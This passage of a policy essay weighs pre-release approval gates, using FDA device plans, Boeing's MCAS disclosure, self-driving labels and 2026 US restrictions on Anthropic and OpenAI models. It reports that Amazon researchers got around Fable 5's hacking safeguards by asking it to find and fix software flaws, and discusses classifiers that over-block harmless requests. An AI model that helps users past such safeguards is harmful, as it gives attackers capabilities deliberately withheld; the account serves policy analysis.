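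The value of that information depends on the quality of the trials behind it. The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy?* (2015) cites a review of 123 studies that companies used to win approval for heart and blood-vessel devices. Only 27% of the studies assigned patients to treatments at random, and only 14% kept patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. An application can meet every published requirement and still leave doctors unsure how well the device works.

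### AI devices that change after approval

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology. Most do one narrow task that reviewers know how to check, and none were generative AI. The 510(k) and De Novo routes probably helped, since each new category made it easier to approve the next product. But image recognition also improved greatly over the same period, and hospitals already had large collections of digital scans for training it, so the number of devices doesn't show how much the categories contributed.

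An AI device can improve after approval if its maker trains it on more data, but a significant change normally needs a new application. To avoid repeated reviews, a company can include a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. In the plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

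Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumors on scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan lets the company add a third brand if the software finds at least 90% of the tumors in 500 new scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the retrained software meets both conditions, the company can release the update the same day. Otherwise, it has to keep working or file a new application. The company can't use the plan to start detecting heart disease, because that would be a different intended use.

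If each update would otherwise need a 90-day review, a plan that covers three updates saves up to 270 days of waiting. A precise description speeds up deployment here because the company and the FDA agree in advance on the task, the conditions, the required level and the evidence. The saving depends on whether the company can predict its changes, which is easier for a tumor detector than for a frontier model.

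### How Boeing described MCAS

Boeing once had a strong reason to keep a product description vague. In 2011 it was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus plane and decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had larger engines mounted higher and farther forward. In some maneuvers the engines pushed the nose up too far, and the control column didn't resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as the rules required. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

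The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs what Boeing told the FAA about this software. In spring 2013, Boeing employees discussed whether to call MCAS a new function. According to an email summarizing the meeting, if they emphasized that it was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS internally, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim", an older system that also moved the stabilizer. A Boeing database entry about the meeting included the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost".

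Much of that cost was pilot training. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots moving to a new version of an airplane. Level A can be as simple as reading a bulletin, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete with lectures or computer lessons. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training, which would have cost Boeing $200 million on an order of 200 planes.

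The description was technically correct, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system. But MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the older function did, and it served a different purpose, changing how the control column felt to the pilot. The House Committee quotes a review by aviation authorities from several countries, which concluded that MCAS should have been treated as novel. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The US Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found that the FAA gave MCAS little attention because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions.

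On the morning of March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign and relied on a description of MCAS that had been wrong for a few hours. The committee couldn't determine whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

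### The crashes and their cost

MCAS took its readings from one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made the software push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots, who had no description of MCAS in their manual, tried to counter it until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

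Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA didn't let it fly again until November 2020. Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion, 100 times the $200 million in the Southwest example. In January 2021 it also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS.

An accurate description would have slowed the airplane's approval, because the FAA would have asked more questions and might have required simulator training. But if the extra review had uncovered the problem, Boeing could have fixed it before the first delivery and avoided a 20-month grounding. The case therefore supports a modest version of the reply, in which accurate descriptions delay approval but keep more planes flying in the long run.

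Poor labeling was only one cause. Boeing designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor and assumed that pilots would respond quickly if it activated by mistake. A typical pilot in Boeing's simulator tests took about 4 seconds, but in 2012 one took more than 10 and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA about that test because no rule specifically required it to. A mechanic had also installed the faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane the day before the crash. On the flight in between, another crew had the same problem, and a third pilot in the cockpit helped them shut off power to the stabilizer. They landed safely without knowing what MCAS was, but their log entry left out the switches they had used.

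Boeing denies hiding the software. Its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and described it as new. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, accept that Boeing disclosed MCAS but argue that it did so in a way meant to avoid scrutiny. The international reviewers offer a less sinister explanation that is also consistent with much of the evidence. They found that the FAA had received the information in fragments, through groups that didn't talk to each other, so nobody there saw how the pieces fit together. A label wouldn't have solved that unless somebody at the FAA also received the whole description and was responsible for checking it.

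In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a pilot's command. This is a better rule than asking whether a system is new, because a company can argue for years about whether MCAS was an addition to Speed Trim but can't easily deny that the software moved the plane by itself.

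Fuller disclosure hasn't made approvals noticeably faster. Two more versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still waiting for certification at the start of 2026, several years behind Boeing's schedule. The delay may have little to do with the disclosure rule, since the FAA became much more cautious after the crashes and Boeing had to redesign the engines' anti-icing system.

### What a self-driving label describes

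Most regulators describe self-driving cars using six levels set out by SAE International, an engineering organization.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with steering or speed | Drives |
| 2 | Helps with steering and speed together | Watches the road constantly and is still the driver |
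| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a competent person could | Nothing |

The levels describe how a company has designed the car to share the driving with a person, not how well it drives. A car that often hits parked vehicles can still be Level 4, and an excellent driver-assistance system is Level 2 if it needs supervision. A label like "Level 4" therefore describes the task the car is designed to do, but gives no evidence that the car can do it.

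The label still has legal consequences. In California, a car at Level 3 or above needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The company has to say where and when the car can drive itself, including the types of road, the speeds and the weather. Another agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. A Level 2 system needs none of these permits, because the law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver.

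Other US states ask for much less, and Rost notes that there is still no comprehensive federal system for self-driving vehicles. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. It didn't get permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. California's gate probably accounts for some of that difference, but San Francisco is also harder to drive in than Phoenix, which has wide streets, little rain and fewer crowds and steep hills.

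### Waymo and Cruise

On August 10, 2023, the Public Utilities Commission gave the same permission to Waymo and to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Both companies ran taxis labeled Level 4 in the same city and had passed the same gate, but they soon fared differently.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, after which the correct response is to pull over, so the car pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, because officials had at first seen video of the crash but not of the dragging.

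Cruise insisted that it had shown officials the whole video. Lawyers the company hired to investigate reported that employees had tried to play it for officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and hadn't pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month.

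Waymo kept expanding, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. It had also published a good deal of evidence about its performance, including a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than expected for human drivers.

No one has shown that California approved anything sooner because of Waymo's safety data. Accurate descriptions of its cars may still have helped Waymo, since a regulator that can trust a company's reports has less reason to suspend its permit, and Cruise's incomplete account of the crash clearly made its position worse. But Waymo's cars may also have been safer, and the company had worked on the technology for longer and had a very rich owner willing to keep losing money. When General Motors gave up, it blamed the time and expense of building a taxi business and growing competition.

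### Tesla's product names

Tesla has described the same product differently to regulators and customers. It told California officials that the driver-assistance system it sold as "Full Self-Driving" was Level 2, so the car didn't need a self-driving permit. In advertisements, the company said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla also warned drivers to pay attention at all times.

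California's DMV began a case against Tesla in 2022, arguing that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled customers. In December 2025 it accepted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV gave the company time to correct its language first. Tesla had already renamed one product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV said it wouldn't impose the suspension. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding that its advertising was false.

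The case shows that officials can correct a product's name without taking it off the road. Tesla kept selling cars throughout the dispute, much as Workado could keep selling its AI detector under the FTC's order. But the correction took more than three years, and many customers bought the system under its old name in the meantime.

Clearer names didn't get Tesla through California's approval process, either. By early 2026, Tesla was offering some rides in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat, while its ride service in California still used human drivers. The difference in the two states' rules is an obvious explanation, but Tesla may also have lacked the evidence that California requires, or preferred to gain experience in Texas first. Adding "Supervised" to a product's name clarifies what customers have to do, but it doesn't make a Level 2 system ready to drive alone.

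### Britain's limits on marketing

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the words a company can use to market a vehicle depend on whether the government has authorized it as self-driving. The government can authorize a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and the Act sets the safety standard at no less than that of careful and competent human drivers. Ministers can reserve certain words for authorized vehicles, and a company that used a reserved word to sell any other vehicle to the public would commit a crime. In 2025 the government consulted on a list that included "self-driving" and "driverless". A separate offense covers marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself, so a company can't avoid the rules by inventing another name.

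Authorization also makes a company responsible for how the vehicle behaves while it drives itself, and protects the person inside from prosecution for most driving offenses during that time. The label is therefore expensive for a company whose car drives badly, which is the condition Michael Spence identified for a signal of quality to work. Such a company would do better to sell its car as driver assistance, while a company with a good car can accept the responsibility and advertise it.

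The arrangement could also discourage companies from offering self-driving products. A company could keep a capable system at Level 2 to avoid legal responsibility, leaving customers to supervise a car that could have driven itself. The UK plans to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet say whether protected names lead to faster approval or to more self-driving cars on British roads.

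## What have government controls on AI releases done so far?

In June 2026 the US government held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each delay lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to show what a permanent gate would do to innovation. But the delays are direct evidence about frontier AI, unlike the histories of drugs and airplanes. They also involved a capability that was already identified, since both companies had said their models were very good at hacking.

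### The June executive order

In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute widely. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, partly in response. A draft had asked developers to give the government up to 90 days' access to certain models before release, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, but the final order asked for up to 30 days.

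*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, applies the review to any "covered frontier model". Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models qualify. A trigger based on capability avoids the weaknesses of counting computation, but this one covers only one kind of danger. A model that was poor at hacking but could help design a pathogen would not be covered.

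Developers had no way to look up the threshold for a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order never defines the term. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warned that the precise threshold might never become public. A developer can find out whether a model it is working on qualifies by asking the government, but the answer doesn't help much in planning the next one.

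Under a disclaimer in the order, nothing in its section on model releases authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer applies only to that section, so officials keep any powers they have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organizations, to use in defending computer systems. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous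 ones would get through.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around those safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

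The legal order came about four hours after that call. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that it arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

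The order was an "is informed" letter, which officials can use to tell one company that it needs an export license for a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to online access to them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised the question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to its model and gets an answer. If it doesn't, much of the order may have had no legal basis.

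On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### Was the withdrawal justified?

The case for the withdrawal begins with the abilities of the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Epoch AI reviewed an earlier version and agreed that the jump in exploiting flaws was real. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have had a tool that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually discover a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

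A major corporate investor in Anthropic had warned officials, and Anthropic wouldn't pause access to the model. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. A delay of that length could do much less harm than a successful attack on a military network. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the report as isolated, and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

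But the report seems to have been weak evidence of danger. Anthropic says the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to its contents.

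Anderljung and colleagues would count only the extra help that a model gives, which was close to zero in these results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though anyone with the report and access to the other models could check it. The finding also doesn't establish how dangerous Fable 5 was. A bypass that produces only routine results still reveals a gap in the safeguards, and a more skilled attacker might have gotten further.

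Other tests are more reassuring on that point. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests than before in ordinary programming, and passes them to a weaker model. The episode therefore kept causing small refusals after July 1, which a record of release dates would not show.

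Some of the sharpest criticism of the procedure came from people who want the government to have a gate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society will bear, but calls this decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. The decision also came after customers had started using the model. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Testing the model with the government before release did not prevent a recall three days later.

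Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which objects to the secrecy, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

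OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials reportedly thought a staged release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

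OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most capable version of the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't put together a complete working attack by itself. The company therefore placed it below the Critical threshold in its safety framework. But on the ExploitBench benchmark, the model was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens.

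That comparison may explain the request, because two weeks earlier an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. If so, OpenAI's careful description didn't prevent a delay and may have helped officials decide that the model needed one.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then launched the model publicly on July 9. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted".

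The official was right that no licensing law covered the launch. But the government had just forced OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, to take its best models offline. The Center for American Progress regards that case as an implicit threat to every other developer, and a government request is harder to refuse after that. OpenAI agreed to the request but said this kind of process shouldn't become the default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cybersecurity defenders.

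The staged release let approved partners use the model while the tests continued, and it let OpenAI find out whether its safeguards were getting in the way of legitimate work.

### What the delays cost

The table shows how long each restriction lasted. The figure of about 20 organizations comes from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a newsletter article.

| Model | Restriction began | Who had access in the meantime | Restriction ended | Length |
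|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12, three days after launch | No customers | July 1 | About 18 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 12, three days after launch | No customers until June 26, then selected US organizations | June 30 | At least 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, the planned launch date | About 20 approved organizations | July 9 | 13 days |

To get a rough idea of the lost revenue, suppose again that a model's revenue falls in a straight line to zero over 26 weeks (182 days) and that competitors keep to their own schedules. A 13-day delay at launch then loses 14% of the total. Fable 5 was on sale for about three and a half days and came back on day 22, so its share lost would be

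((182 − 3.5)² − (182 − 22)²)/182² ≈ 19%

With a 52-week window, the losses fall to about 7% for GPT-5.6 and 10% for Fable 5. Losses of this size matter if labs recover much of their spending in the first few months, as Ball argues.

The true losses were probably smaller. Both companies kept selling their older models, and Anthropic would have lost money from a monthly Claude subscriber only if that person cancelled. The two companies' delays also overlapped, so not all competitors kept to their schedules. The formula may also leave out some costs. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, and Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, called the order the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations. Investors may now expect similar interruptions.

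It is harder to tell how much harm the delays prevented. If federal agencies used the time to repair their systems, they may have stopped attacks that the public will never hear about. Blocking the technique in the Amazon report probably prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have gotten the same results from older models.

The withdrawal also hurt defenders. About 200 firms with access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software, lost the newest version for at least two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so many defenders lost only the advantage Mythos 5 had over the next best tool.

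RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, warned in late June that these controls could slow US innovation and help Chinese competitors. Eighteen days is too short to test that prediction, because companies decide which model to train many months before launch. Any effect would show up later.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 also told officials to design the voluntary review process by August 1. They finished around the deadline, showed the framework to a few companies on August 4 and decided not to publish it. Many people had expected to see the details because the order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who replied that an unclassified document doesn't have to be public.

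People who attended the meetings described the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose developers haven't published the weights) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

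Even the companies invited to see the rules have had trouble following them, because they can't reread them. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that these companies weren't allowed to scan or photograph the final document and were essentially relying on memory. Companies that weren't invited know less. Semafor found concern in the industry that they might not volunteer for a review they don't understand, in which case only well-connected developers would use the government's gate.

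This partly supports the argument that gates favor large firms. Fortune (2026) described smaller labs as unhappy with the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview and that groups on the left and right wanted the text published. Many small companies have models too weak to be covered, so for now they mainly face uncertainty about what will happen if they catch up.

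The exclusion of open models also leaves a large gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. Castro's argument that a US gate would burden American companies while foreign models remain available therefore applies well to this framework. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. That change would still affect only developers who agreed to take part.

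Test results have also become less public. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Officials can still use unpublished results to decide whether to allow a release, but hospitals and banks can't use them to choose a model, so buyers lose part of the benefit that a gate is supposed to bring them.

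Conner's list of questions still open in October included who had seen the framework and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### How much of the delay came from poor identification?

The reply to the objection predicts that reviewers who can't tell which systems are dangerous will restrict all of them. In June, the US government restricted Mythos but let other models stay on sale. An official told Axios that the other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't pass the bar set by Mythos. Officials could leave most of the market alone because they knew which capability they feared. That knowledge was also the reason they intervened at all, since Anthropic's accurate warning about Mythos in April helped lead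 to the June restrictions.

In the Fable 5 dispute, both sides knew that the underlying model was a powerful hacking tool. They disagreed about how much of that power a user could access despite the safeguards, and the industry had no standard for describing how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started drafting a standard. It would score each jailbreak on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could obtain it.

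According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first of these. Running the same prompts on a few older models might have taken a day or two, so a shared scale could have shortened the dispute considerably, or prevented it if both sides had trusted the results.

Anthropic couldn't have learned what the government wanted from better measurement, however. Wingrove and Metz reported in late June that it was unclear what the company had to do to satisfy officials, who had said only that they would lift the restrictions once they had dealt with their security concerns. The new classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but nobody outside the talks knows whether 90% would have been enough. If the model's return depended on the government first strengthening its own systems, no test of the model could have brought it back sooner.

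OpenAI had the same difficulty. However carefully it described GPT-5.6, it couldn't compare the description with a classified threshold. A published threshold would have let OpenAI plan for a review and start it earlier, so that some of the 13 days overlapped with its own testing.

Political influence is much harder to measure, because an official with a political motive can also give a security reason. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer couldn't tell whether the June order came from concern about safety or dislike of the company.

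The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that it wasn't simply acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 delay to show that the government was not singling Anthropic out. The controls on Anthropic also ended after 18 days, although its dispute with the Pentagon continued. But OpenAI received a request and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic received a legal order and kept none. This may be because Fable 5 was already public and Anthropic had refused to pull it. With only two companies to compare and no published reasons, it is impossible to be sure.

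That uncertainty is itself harmful, because a developer that suspects political motives will spend money on lobbying whether or not the suspicion is correct, as Castro predicted. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would also help honest officials, who could show that they had held both companies to the same standard.

### China's registration system

China has required approval for many public AI services since August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Research systems and tools that the Chinese public can't use are exempt.

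Some of the passing scores are public. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it isn't supposed to answer, and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. The 5% limit would be useful in any gate because it penalizes a company for making its model too cautious.

Published scores haven't made the process predictable. An employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and that approval took months. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until August 31, after the regulator approved it. Baidu may have needed some of those five months to improve the product anyway.

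China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. China also has some of the world's best open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, so a country can have both a mandatory gate and a strong AI industry. But Chinese companies have a huge domestic market, many skilled engineers and generous government support, and they might have done even better without the gate. The count of registered services also leaves out anyone who gave up before applying.

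China's assessment is also a poor model for a hazard test because much of it concerns what a chatbot may say, including about politics. The rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that American officials with similar power could demand political concessions, for example by asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The institute prefers the voluntary tests that CAISI already runs. The events of June show that voluntary tests don't remove this danger if officials can use another law against a company that displeases them.

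### The EU's late standards

The EU's problem was that its criteria weren't ready. The AI Act puts extra duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a company must check that the system meets the Act's requirements and state its accuracy in the instructions. The company usually does the check itself, so this is a legal gate without an official who approves each product.

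The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives engineers little guidance. European standards organizations were supposed to turn such phrases into technical standards, and companies that followed those standards could presume they were complying with the law. The organizations missed their 2025 deadlines, which is partly why the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, most of which were due to start in August 2026. The EU then moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

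The separate duties for the largest general-purpose models began in August 2025 and don't require the government's approval before release, so the postponement is weak evidence about frontier models. It does suggest that companies and buyers both lose when a legislature sets a deadline before anyone has worked out how to measure compliance. Companies that prepared early spent money on requirements that could still change, and buyers will wait 12 to 16 months longer, depending on the product, for the accuracy figures they were due under the law. If the original date had stood, companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant or keep their products off the market.

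## How well can capabilities be identified before release?

A regulator with finished standards still needs tests that show whether a system meets them. The case for accurate identification depends on how good those tests are. In the earlier example with 100 systems, a test no better than a coin toss never justified a gate.

A tester reaches a claim about a system's capabilities in five steps: choose a capability, build tasks that require it, draw out the system's best performance, score the results, and infer what the system could do in the real world. If each step had a 90% chance of being sound, and the errors were independent, all five would be sound only about 59% of the time.

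### Choosing the capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A typing test is a valid measure of typing speed but a poor measure of writing ability.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree means the same rise in temperature. Every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, so a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark could be a bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%. This is a serious problem for measuring how much a new model improves on earlier ones. It matters less for a gate with a concrete threshold, such as being able to break into a certain kind of network, because the reviewer only has to know whether the model meets that threshold.

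A single name can also cover several capabilities. "Hacking" includes both finding a software flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Only one, from Microsoft, focuses explicitly on defense. A reviewer with these scores would learn a lot about what an attacker could do with a model but very little about how much it would help a defender, and so could easily miss a false refusal.

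### Building the tasks

Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how saturation makes scores less informative. In their model,

score = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic error, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. Each question adds to B the amount

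weight × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that all models get right or all get wrong doesn't help distinguish between them. The last term, z, is high if developers or their models have effectively seen the question before, for example in training data.

Suppose a new benchmark has 100 questions of exactly the right difficulty, each adding 1 to B. A year later, 80 of them are too easy to separate the leading models, and 5 of the other 20 have leaked into training data. B has fallen from 100 to 15, so the random error is nearly seven times as large. The leaked questions also raise scores without improving the underlying skill.

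Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within 18 months of its introduction. According to an Anthropic text republished by 53AI, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A gate with a 40-hour threshold couldn't use that result, because the true figure might be above or below 40 hours.

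Some benchmark tasks are also impossible. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review, tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. If a regulator set a capability threshold at a raw score of 75%, no model would reach it, however dangerous it was.

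Hard, fair benchmark questions are expensive because only a few experts can write them, and the cost rises as models improve. Esposito and Zhang argue that private benchmark makers invest too little because they collect only part of a good test's value to society. They recommend public funding, with the procedures published and the current questions kept secret. Secrecy prevents leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to notice impossible tasks like those in ExploitGym.

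### Drawing out the best performance

A model's test score depends on how much computation it may use while answering, what software the testers connect it to, and how they word the instructions. Developers use the term "elicitation" for the work of finding a good setup.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways people can get more out of a model without improving the model itself.

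| Source of the gain | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The model uses more computation while answering | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens |
| Systems | Someone connects the model to tools or other software | Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown, exploitable software flaw |
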